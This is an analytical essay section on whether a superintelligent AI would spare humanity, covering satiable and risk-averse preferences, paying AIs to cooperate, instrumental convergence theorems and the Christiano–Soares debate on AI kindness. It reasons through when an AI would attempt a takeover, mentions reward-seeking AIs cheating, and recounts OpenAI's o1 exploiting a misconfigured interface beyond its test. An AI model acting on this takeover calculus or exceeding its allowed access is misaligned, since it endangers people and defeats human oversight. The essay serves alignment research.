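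The speed of light also gives an AI reason to fear its own growth, because it cannot closely supervise agents that it sends to other stars. Chakrabarti warns that their goals might drift until they threaten it, which is Salib's problem on a much larger scale. He suggests that by sparing humans the AI could help establish a norm against killing one's creators, which might later protect it from its own creations. He concedes that such norms arose among short-lived humans who live close together and think alike, and that they probably would not apply to AIs without changes. An AI that feared its agents would also have simpler remedies, such as sending fewer of them or designing them so that their goals could not change.

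Chakrabarti's letter and the original appeal both argue that AIs should respect human property to protect their own. A 2023 reply, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, argues against preserving humanity. It objects that an AI spread across one network of hardware may not need markets, and that one intent on extermination has no trading partners to lose.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) develops the idea of stronger powers furthest. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, the owners of a simulation, or a god. These beings might have norms that a new superintelligence could have both moral and self-interested reasons to follow. A superintelligence that was a good cosmic citizen would be modest and cooperative, and might use only a permitted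 share of its resources for its own purposes.

Such a host might not take humanity's side. Bostrom warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable. He also suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make it much more likely that they never do. He notes that some self-interested reasons to obey depend on uncertainty, which may not last. He makes this point about a better-informed humanity, but it would also apply to a superintelligence that became convinced nobody was watching.

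The AI would also have to work out what the host wants. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) describes several kinds of advanced civilisation whose wishes might conflict. Some might expand, if only to keep resources from their rivals. Others might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing, and stop anyone from taking their resources in the meantime. Some might not care what happens elsewhere, and others might hide because they expect any meeting to end in war. An AI that came to share this fear would have good reason not to build anything visible from another star. It would also have reason to silence Earth's radio transmitters, and it might harm the people who use them.

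## AIs whose wants can be fully met

An AI whose wants were fully met would not want what humans have, whereas an AI that spares humans because it needs them or fears the consequences of harming them may still want it. Whether an AI's wants can be fully met depends on its preferences. A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully, and insatiable if more resources always satisfy it better.

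### How much is enough

In the price-of-decency model, the sated agent gained nothing beyond 5 units. A smoother version is bounded utility, which keeps rising with resources but never passes a ceiling. One example is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the agent's resources. Logarithmic and linear utility have no ceiling.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate that a spacefaring civilisation could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars. The table uses the upper figure and assumes that each agent starts with one star. The last column gives the number of stars that the agent, if it got them for certain, would value as highly as a gamble with equal chances of ending up with all 10^20 or just one.

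| Utility | Stars needed for 99 percent of the possible utility | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99 percent of them | Half of them |
| Logarithmic | 63 percent of them | 10 billion |
| Bounded | About 460 | About 70 |

The logarithmic agent is almost as hard to satisfy as the linear one, but it would accept a much smaller sure amount, 10 billion stars, which is only a ten-billionth of the total. If there were a hundred times as many stars to win, the sure amount would be a hundred times larger for the linear agent and ten times larger for the logarithmic one, while the bounded agent would still accept 70.

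However, an AI whose wants can be fully met may still need a great deal to meet them. One that needs 460 stars would be terrible to live near, even though an AI with the same formula measured in dollars would be nearly content with $460.

Bostrom calls values "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) suggests that some human values are like this but that hedonistic utilitarianism is not, because it values one more happy mind equally whether ten or ten billion already exist. In a later paper, Bostrom and colleagues argue that great abundance makes it easy to satisfy resource-satiable values that have a little support and no direct opposition. They say it then matters most that the powerful have at least a little generosity, which the paper calls "epsilon-magnanimity".

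### Paying an AI in what it wants

Training may give AIs some unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) that developers should consider satisfying these wants, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. The most likely example is a desire for high scores. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, so a model could come to want the score itself and cheat to get it. Developers could satisfy this want by giving the model a high score, which takes almost no resources.

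Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Evolution made people care intensely about food, and almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving, yet hunger is compatible with being a good person. Stable societies therefore try to ensure that people can eat without stealing. A trainer can use hunger to control a dog only while the trainer can see the dog and controls all the food. Developers who leave an AI's wants unmet to control it are in a weaker position when they ask it for safety research that they cannot easily check.

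The proposal includes a way of working out how much to pay:

1. Take a typical task, and fix a neutral outcome that the AI gets if developers catch it misbehaving, such as an average score.
2. Choose how close to fully satisfied the AI should be, for example 0.99.
3. Find a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99 percent chance of the cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
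4. Repeat this for other tasks, then give the AI the appropriate payment whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

Suppose an AI values the neutral outcome at 0, the best outcome achievable with few resources at 1, and the reward developers offer for cooperating at 0.99. If it believes with probability c that developers will deliver the reward, cooperating is worth 0.99c to it. If a successful takeover would get it nothing better than the outcome it values at 1, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 0.99c. An AI that is 90 percent sure of being rewarded would need a chance of success above about 89 percent to rebel.

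Mallen tried a simple version on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal. He asked Claude to explain how the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution, and offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first of two chats, Claude chose the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. Mallen could learn little from this choice, because he had mistakenly capped the alternative at $50, which made the donation at least as good. In the second chat, Mallen raised the cap to $60, and Claude refused to choose either option.

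Neither chat measured a preference, and Claude knew what the experiment was looking for. A summary of its reasoning in the second chat included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen thinks Claude may have regarded such wants as something to deny. The full procedure would rely on an AI's choices across many real tasks, which this trial did not attempt. Even the full procedure would miss some wants. Developers can vary an AI's score from one task to the next, but they can't honestly run repeated experiments on its wish to have its weights (the numbers that make up the model) stored forever.

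Mallen thinks identifying which of an AI's wants are easy to satisfy, accurately and completely, is probably the biggest obstacle to the proposal at present. Even if developers managed this and the AI's unintended wants were all easy to satisfy, AIs would still be likely to take control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. Satisfying these wants could also backfire earlier. If 90 percent of an AI's unintended motives are easy to satisfy and 10 percent are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones would leave the ambitious ones to drive its behavior, although the AI would still fear losing what developers give it. A satisfied AI might also give up on a task, for example when its code fails a test for the tenth time. Developers could train it to keep trying, but that might make it care more about success and less about what they give it.

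### The one want that is never met

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to have only satiable wants. A person's need for oxygen is satiable, but a wish to make the world better usually isn't, and a person with both is insatiable overall. Similarly, if one part of a utility function levels off and another keeps rising, their sum keeps rising. So even if a single nuclear power plant could satisfy nearly all of an AI's goals, one remaining goal could still give the AI a use for every star.

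They expect an AI to have many wants, and each one raises the chance that at least one is insatiable. If an AI had 50 wants, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being satiable, the chance that all were satiable would be about 8 percent. Real wants would not be independent, since the same training produces them all, so the chance could be much higher or lower.

An ambition can also stay hidden because it is hard to achieve. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe talking to people who say they have no vast ambitions. They ask whether these people would accept if a friendly genie offered to wipe out malaria and warned them honestly about any side effects. Someone who would say yes has a large ambition but no easy way to pursue it. A superintelligence would find many more things easy.

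An AI with a single, simple goal may not stop once it has met that goal, as with Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that only wants one particular car to be red. It could keep checking the colour and build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

But the benefit of more checking and defence is limited, unlike the benefit of more paperclips, so an AI can always want more of them and still be unwilling to risk much to get them. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that the car is red and will stay red. Using every star in reach could then raise its utility by at most 0.001. It would take the stars if doing so carried no risk, but not if it carried more than about a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the car.

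### When a satisfied AI would attempt a takeover

An AI can want more without being willing to take risks for it, so Mallen's view and Yudkowsky and Soares's view can both be right. Suppose an AI's utility runs from 0 to 1. It gets 0.99 from an easily met want, such as a high score, and up to 0.01 from its share of all resources. Its developers fully satisfy the first want, and its share of resources is close to zero, so cooperating is worth about 0.99. A successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0, so an attempt is worth p, its chance of success. The AI attempts a takeover only if p is greater than about 0.99.

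A purely linear agent with a guaranteed millionth of all resources would risk that share for any chance of total control better than one in a million. Humans would be much safer with an agent that was also insatiable but wouldn't gamble at such long odds.

The first AI holds back only because its developers satisfy the want that is easy to meet. If they satisfied only half of it, cooperating would be worth 0.495, and the AI would attempt a takeover if it had a roughly even chance of succeeding. For the AI to hold back, it must also stand to lose something if a takeover fails. The next table shows how its decision changes if it would keep part of what it gets from the easily met want after a failed attempt.

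| Part of the cheap want still satisfied after failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 99 percent |
| 90 percent | 91 percent |
| 99 percent | 50 percent |
| All | Any chance above zero |

In the last row, taking an asteroid that nobody else wants doesn't risk any of the AI's payment, so even a tiny gain from the extra resources is reason enough to take it. An AI like this could leave humans alone for a long time while continuing to expand.

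As the AI's abilities improve, its chance of defeating humans rises, but the chance it needs before it would try stays at 99 percent. It can also wait, because developers keep satisfying its main want. Satisfied wants therefore deter an AI only until it is nearly certain to succeed.

Removing the ambitious 1 percent would not completely solve the problem. Suppose an AI wants only high scores but sees a 3 percent chance that humans will stop providing them. Cooperating gives it a 97 percent chance of keeping its scores, so it would prefer a takeover that had a 98 percent chance of success and would secure them for good. Like the AI guarding its red car, it would seize power to protect something it already had.

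### Designs for limited ambition

Designers could try to build modest wants into an AI rather than rely on it having them by accident. One old idea is a satisficer, an AI that searches only until it finds a plan that is good enough. Asked to be 95 percent sure of making 32 paperclips, it could bend some wire. But the rule also allows more extreme plans, such as building a powerful paperclip maximiser, and the AI would choose whichever acceptable plan it happened to find first.

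Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to lazy AIs. A lazy person who could create a tireless servant to do all future work might well do so. For the same reason, a lazy AI could build a harder-working AI. It could also "cure" its own laziness if that were easy, as *Can we just make it lazy?* suggests, since being a satisficer gives it no reason to remain one.

They expect that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a superficial change, which would not last once the AI was smart enough to cure cancer and could modify itself. This is mainly because an agent that simply pushes the world in one direction seems simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little, never too hard, and never builds anything else to push harder. They accept that this prediction is hard to explain fully. They also think companies would have little interest in selling lazy AIs.

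A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard an AI searches for the best plan. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they would achieve the goal. It then picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was originally. If one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, each choice the quantilizer makes has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing one.

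A quantilizer's guarantee is reassuring for a single choice but not for 10,000. It also depends on the actions the quantilizer starts with. If these come from AI researchers, they will include building more powerful AIs, which could easily rank in the best 1 percent. Like a satisficer, a quantilizer has no built-in reason to design its successor to work the same way.

Bostrom suggests adding a bounded value to whatever else the AI wants. Apart from a tiny extra term, and as long as the main value is not negative, his formula is

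U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

Here U₁ is the main value, which may have no limit, U₂ is a second value that runs from 0 to 1, and γ (gamma) sets how much U₂ matters. Suppose U₁ is the number of paperclips, U₂ is how well humans are doing, and γ is 0.1. The AI would give up as much as 9 percent of its paperclips to raise U₂ from 0 to 1, however many it had, so U₂ would never become negligible. The AI would also have reason to preserve both values when it modified itself, as it would with any final goal. But it would expand as eagerly as any paperclip maximiser, and designers would still have to define U₂ correctly and get the AI to care about it.

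### Risk-averse AIs

Recent work has concentrated on risk aversion. In an early talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on Carl Shulman's ideas, Salamon imagined a young AI in a box. If it tried to escape, it would have an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance that humans would catch it and shut it down. If it cooperated, it would get a small reward. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate.

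Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill develop the idea in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They want companies to train AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their ideal is the bounded utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly its utility levels off.

Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and the AI sees only a 51 percent chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it. Failure and a broken promise would each leave it with nothing. Since winning the universe is worth almost exactly 1, a payment of x dollars is enough if

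0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is above 100 × ln(51), or about $393. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, that equals a wage of around 10 cents a day. If α is one millionth, the payment rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be a bargain for superintelligent work. A daily wage would not deter an AI that ignored the future. Thompson saw this danger in giving powerful AIs only short-term goals.

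More generally, if p is the chance that rebellion succeeds and c is the chance of payment, the AI needs at least

x = −(1/α) ln(1 − p/c)

As p approaches c, the payment rises without limit. If p is at least c, no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI almost certain to win. They hope weaker AIs, paid for honest work, would help people align the stronger ones.

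A different problem is that too much risk aversion can make an AI choose theft when the theft is likely to succeed. With α at 0.01, an AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10, but with α at 1, it would try to steal the $10.

Thornley and MacAskill also answer the objection that an AI trained to be cautious only about points in a game might still want something else, such as paperclips, without limit. They would train it with real money and computing power, which an AI can turn into almost anything it wants. If it valued each extra paperclip as much as the last and knew how to buy them, it would take gambles that training penalises. They argue that training would probably change what the AI wants rather than make it irrational or mistaken about money, because those flaws would hurt its performance elsewhere.

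This argument has a gap, because training would have almost nothing to correct in an AI that gets half its possible utility from the bounded function and half from its share of all resources. In gambles over a few hundred dollars, its share of the universe hardly changes, so it behaves almost exactly like the ideal AI. But it would attempt a takeover with about an even chance of success, no matter what reasonable sum humans offered it.

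A risk-averse AI is more likely than a satisficer to stay cautious when it modifies itself. It consistently maximises a utility function, so traders could not exploit it with a series of bets that leaves it worse off. Facing many gambles would not make it give up its caution either, because an agent with this particular function that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together. A risk-neutral successor would take risks that the AI considers terrible, so the AI has a reason to keep its successors cautious.

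Risk aversion can be dangerous in an AI that cares about more than money. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a risk-averse AI devoted only to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something worse. They advise against giving a risk-averse AI the goal of maximising welfare, and think risk aversion fits better with following instructions. They also argue that payments would usually make cooperation attractive even to an AI worried about catastrophe, because it could use the money to make a catastrophe less bad.

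Risk aversion does not make an AI stop acquiring resources. Thornley and MacAskill point out that diminishing marginal utility describes which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work for another dollar. They want AIs to work just as hard when rich, so that the AIs remain useful. Such an AI would avoid risky investments, so its resources would grow more slowly, but it would still accept any it could get safely.

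A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious AIs would give humans no warning, since they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that humans could pay AIs to reveal their misalignment, which would provide a warning without the damage of a failed rebellion. This would work only if the AIs expected to gain more from confessing than from waiting until they were stronger.

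Researchers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles would have to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. They then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes that included a safe option labelled "Cooperate". The original model chose this option 2 percent of the time. The most effective methods, including training on examples of cautious choices, raised this to around 70 percent. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 percent, and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran raised it to 39 percent. The researchers found similar effects in other models, but concluded that the caution was not yet consistent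 enough to be a reliable failsafe.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) presents a method that trains a model on a written description of its intended character. The paper reports that this matches or beats existing methods without any labelled examples. Descriptions of what the model is like worked better than instructions about what to do. The training also changed other safety-relevant behaviour, so developers would need to check for side effects.

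These results are an encouraging sign that caution can extend beyond the gambles used in training. But the high-stakes choices in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were hypothetical, and the models were far too weak to take over anything. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about an AI that can reflect on its own caution and rewrite itself, which is a much harder test.

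## The case against expecting restraint by default

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that trained caution would last. More broadly, they think neither intelligence nor wealth automatically brings any kind of restraint, so a superintelligence will have it only if somebody manages to build it in. The AI could do great harm just by being good at achieving its goals and indifferent to people.

### An agent that is indifferent to a region

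Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each with a set of possible states. At every step, an agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there, and some actions produce new resources that it can use anywhere. Resources include energy, matter, technology, and the means of reaching distant regions. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value across all regions.

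Suppose an agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, so every possible state of that region has the same value to it. Its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it replaces the resources it uses and yields extra, as building solar panels eventually does. If the region offers a cheap lunch, the agent can spare the resources to start it, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the humans' region.

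The result extends to an agent that cares a little about what happens in the humans' region. Let D be how much more the agent values the best state of that region than the worst, and let G be what it would gain elsewhere by using the region's resources. If G is greater than D, the agent uses the resources. This is close to the price-of-decency condition, with D in place of v. But the proof does not show that G is large, and G could be tiny for a very rich agent with diminishing returns.

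An agent can extract resources without destroying anything, for example by buying zinc from the region's inhabitants. In the model, the agent trades as long as trade gets it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a much more powerful agent to gain more by rearranging the region to suit itself, and comparative advantage would not prevent that.

The Bit Universe, a toy example in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", suggests that even an agent that cares about a region may be bad for the people in it. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives the 1s in some regions more weight than those in others. If it gives the humans' region no weight, and there are enough 0s to change in other regions, it burns all the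 bits in the humans' region or all but one. If it gives the humans' region some weight, it may turn many of the bits there into 1s, but it burns the others and leaves at most one 0. Humans would presumably want a more complicated pattern, which they would lose in both cases.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Tipler, who thinks AIs would leave Earth alone because space has so much more to offer. They reply that an agent that mines the asteroids can also mine Earth, and has reason to skip it only if stripping the planet would use more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. By their figures, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning the biosphere would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunshine on the same land. That is very little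 for an AI that could soon have the Sun's energy, but any net gain would give an agent reason to do it if it were indifferent to what it destroyed.

The model's agent is highly idealised. It always finds the best plan, stands outside the world it acts on, and can act in every region at once. A real AI with few machines would have to decide where to send them first. It might leave Earth until later, or start there because the machines were already on it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that a powerful system that roughly maximised its utility would very probably strip the region of its resources if it could work out how.

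### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* similarly argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily give something up just because the loss would be tiny. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that built a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures its light, would have to give up that fraction of the light to leave a hole for Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and the fact that he would never miss it does not mean he will give it to you.

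Yudkowsky uses this comparison to rebut only the claim that superintelligences would leave humanity alone, even if they did not care about it, because the solar system is so large. The rebuttal succeeds because sparing Earth would still mean a tiny loss, and an AI that saw no value in Earth's survival would have no reason to accept it. The comparison does not show that an AI would see no value in Earth's survival. Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and Yudkowsky says that nearly everything depends on whether he wants it. He argues separately that AIs won't want to spare us.

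A wasteful AI would be no safer. If Bernard Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make about 2.2 billion of them, but there are far more things than that to buy, so he would probably miss any particular one. An AI that cared about people would not need much of the solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

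The comparison also assumes that some AI would want all the Sun's light. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure makes this likely, even apart from the argument about insatiable wants. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model by asking it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured interface that controlled the test machines, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the string.

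That is good evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but not of a wish to acquire resources after the task was over. The same persistence and ingenuity would matter much more in an AI that pursued a long-term goal of its own.

### Side effects and rivals

An AI might make Earth unliveable without wanting anything on it. A Dyson shell with no hole to let light through to Earth would cut off the planet's sunlight, even if its builder never thought about the planet. An indifferent agent has no reason to take even the very easy precautions that people usually hope for from someone who has no wish to hurt them.

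Some AIs would also have a reason to act against humans deliberately. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's warning that humans might be threats to a superintelligence as well as a source of materials. The greatest threat would probably be a rival superintelligence built by humans, which could endanger even an AI that had already left for the asteroid belt.

But removing a threat need not mean killing anyone. Tarsney points out that one agent can sometimes gain power without anyone else losing it. In his example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each has complete power over it because the others are so meek that they would accept any topping. If the friends want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power comes partly at the expense of another's. An AI worried about rivals would probably have to take away humans' ability to build them, for example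 by controlling the factories that make advanced chips. It could then leave people alive if it had a reason to.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an advanced AI might well spare humans out of kindness, by which he means giving at least some weight to what existing weak agents want. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, but he thinks others are far too sure that it would kill everyone. Humans have some of this kindness. They kill cows for meat, but he doubts they would kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

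The next table shows what such small shares would mean if an AI controlled the Sun's entire output.

| Share of the Sun's output given to humans | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives | Compared with the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 2,200 times as much | 480 million times as much |
| One billionth | 2.2 times as much | 480,000 times as much |
| One trillionth | 0.2 percent | 480 times as much |

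A billionth would be enough to leave Earth its sunlight. A trillionth would not, although it could still power habitats for everyone alive.

Christiano's main evidence is that the only highly intelligent species we know has this kind of kindness. He finds it odd to be 90 percent sure that AIs' kindness would be less than one part in a trillion when humans' is more than one part in a million. He also expects an AI to have a messy collection of preferences, so kindness would have many chances to be among them. The same arithmetic supports the argument that an AI with many wants will probably have an insatiable one. If 50 wants each had an independent 5 percent chance of including some kindness, the chance that at least one did would be about 92 percent. Both arguments could be right about the same AI, which would then never stop expanding but would set aside a little for us.

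Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents that AI development would not repeat. Humans had to trade favours, for example, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less exceptional, because other kinds of mind will probably have some causes of their own. He accepts that training could remove kindness if it went on long enough in situations where being kind was a serious handicap. Otherwise, he argues, a preference that uses a millionth of an agent's resources is too small a handicap for selection to remove.

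Soares agrees that humans might have an enjoyable future if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he objects that an AI could satisfy them in many other ways. It might grant people's wishes, for example, with only the most careful wishers surviving the results. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the AI should make the baby grow up first. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship, even though the fish as they are now might not welcome the change.

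Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the other party objects. If humans tried to help a weaker species and its members said they would hate the result, most people would try something else. People would not need a complete theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection to see that the creatures did not want to die. This argument seems right for an AI that cares about people's actual preferences, but it does not help with one that cares about some idealised version of those preferences.

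Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, expects an AI to end up with the idealised version of kindness. He thinks a mind that reflected enough would find the concept of kindness incoherent, and that he himself might eventually see no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones that could exist. An AI that reached this conclusion might replace humans with beings it considered more deserving. Christiano doubts that most people would agree with Habryka, however long they reflected.

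The debate led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with the wrong values would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its tastes, instead of killing them. Those humans would survive, but possibly not as anything we would recognise as ourselves. A single example of a kind species cannot settle how often kindness appears, but it makes it hard to defend near-certainty that AIs will have none.

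### Models trained on human text

Current AI models begin by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so their values may be less alien than those of a mind picked at random. Christiano notes that developers also train them to imitate people who behave kindly, and that being kind to humans is a good strategy during training. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, suggests that AIs might therefore care about humans about as much as humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want such a civilisation to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort.

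A commenter replied that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and endangered species, so an AI that learned from them might be no better. Another pointed out that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. Both are right about the record, which is why it matters so much how many resources an AI would need to preserve us. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model that has learned what kindness is may still lack the motive to be kind. Even so, training on human text is a reason to expect more concern for us than the Bit Universe's agent has.

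### Survival without power

If AIs do care slightly about humans, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humans will survive, possibly in great comfort, but with almost none of the universe and no prospect of getting more. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat and eggs, but the post argues that a superintelligence with mature technology would have no use for human labour and so no similar reason to make people miserable. Only matter and energy would be scarce, so it could share its knowledge freely and give humans things as well designed as anything it made for itself.

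That scarcity would still matter a great deal. According to the post, about four billion galaxies are within reach. Humans confined to a small part of one could not grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because a fixed amount of matter can do only so much computing. They would also run out of resources sooner after the stars had burned out, because they would have a smaller store.

According to one commenter, this outcome depends on a narrow range of concern, because humanity would die out if AIs cared slightly less, and AIs would share real power if they cared slightly more. The range may be wider, since the shares in the table above differ by a factor of a million and any of them could keep people alive. Another commenter suggested that an impatient AI might convert the biosphere into computers immediately because it valued a quick start more than it valued people. The post's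 author conceded that a sufficiently stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

### From useful to likely

The argument so far has assumed that an AI will pursue resources because they are useful to it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Pessimists need the third claim, and evidence for the first is not enough to establish it.

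Gallow asks what we can conclude about an agent if we know nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible ones. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. So random desires give her no general tendency to prefer dismantling the Earth to staying at home.

He does find three biases. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. To illustrate the third bias, suppose she can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If how much she likes each prize is independently random, today's prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits with a probability of 90 percent.

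However, an agent can want more choices without wanting to stay alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She is much more likely to play, because most of the possible plans start with playing. Gallow adds that killing all humans might leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to create new decisions.

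A reader of Gallow's draft objected that comparing options in pairs hides the convergence. Suppose Sia has 100 plans, all equally likely to be the best, and 99 of them begin with improving her technology. If we compare any two plans, either is equally likely to be better, but there is a 99 percent chance that the best of all 100 begins with improving her technology. Gallow replied that he wanted results that hold in every decision an agent could face, not in one scenario. That is a fair defence of his theorems, but the danger depends on the scenario we are in. In the real world, energy and computing power make a great many plans possible, and Gallow's own finding about later choices suggests that this matters.

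Gallow also points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to make it because he would rather have the time. Some people answer that a superintelligence would find it much easier to acquire resources. Gallow replies that this assumes something about what Sia wants, since a drawback is just something an agent would prefer to avoid. He is right about time and effort, which she might mind very much or not at all. But most agents have uses for fuel and materials, and better technology would let nearly any of them get more of both for each unit they use up.

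### Counting options

A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 gives another reason to expect agents to keep their options open. They shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world and show that, under most shuffles, the agent does better by moving to where it can reach more states. An agent that is switched off can't reach any other state, so under most shuffles it does better by avoiding being switched off.

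Thorstad responds with a thought experiment that replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled agents will choose to go there, and the shutdown problem disappears. If this seems absurd because any intelligent agent would see little difference between one flock of sheep and another, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad also observes that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do with shuffled ones.

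Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties by defining power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, nearly any agent will choose it.

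Most real choices add some options and remove others, and then the ranking of positions by power often fails. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 percent, leaving the others at about 17 percent each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome entirely. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 50 percent chance of that outcome instead of 33 percent.

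This difficulty nearly disappears for an agent within reach of absolute power. Agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please would both benefit from being able to bring about almost anything with near-certainty. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seizing it would carry heavy costs or risks. In a world of many strong rivals, by contrast, an agent that sought power might be giving up a quiet life for a poor chance of success, so the usefulness of power is a much weaker reason to expect it to try. His analysis therefore supports fears about a single dominant superintelligence more than fears about the AIs that come before it.

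### Whether a rational agent must protect its goals

Goal protection is one of the five means on Bostrom's list, and optimists also rely on it to keep a kind AI kind. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an AI to protect its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser switches its goal to making staples. After the switch, it is not failing to pursue any goal it has, because making paperclips is no longer its goal. They conclude that it never neglects a required means to a goal it has at the time.

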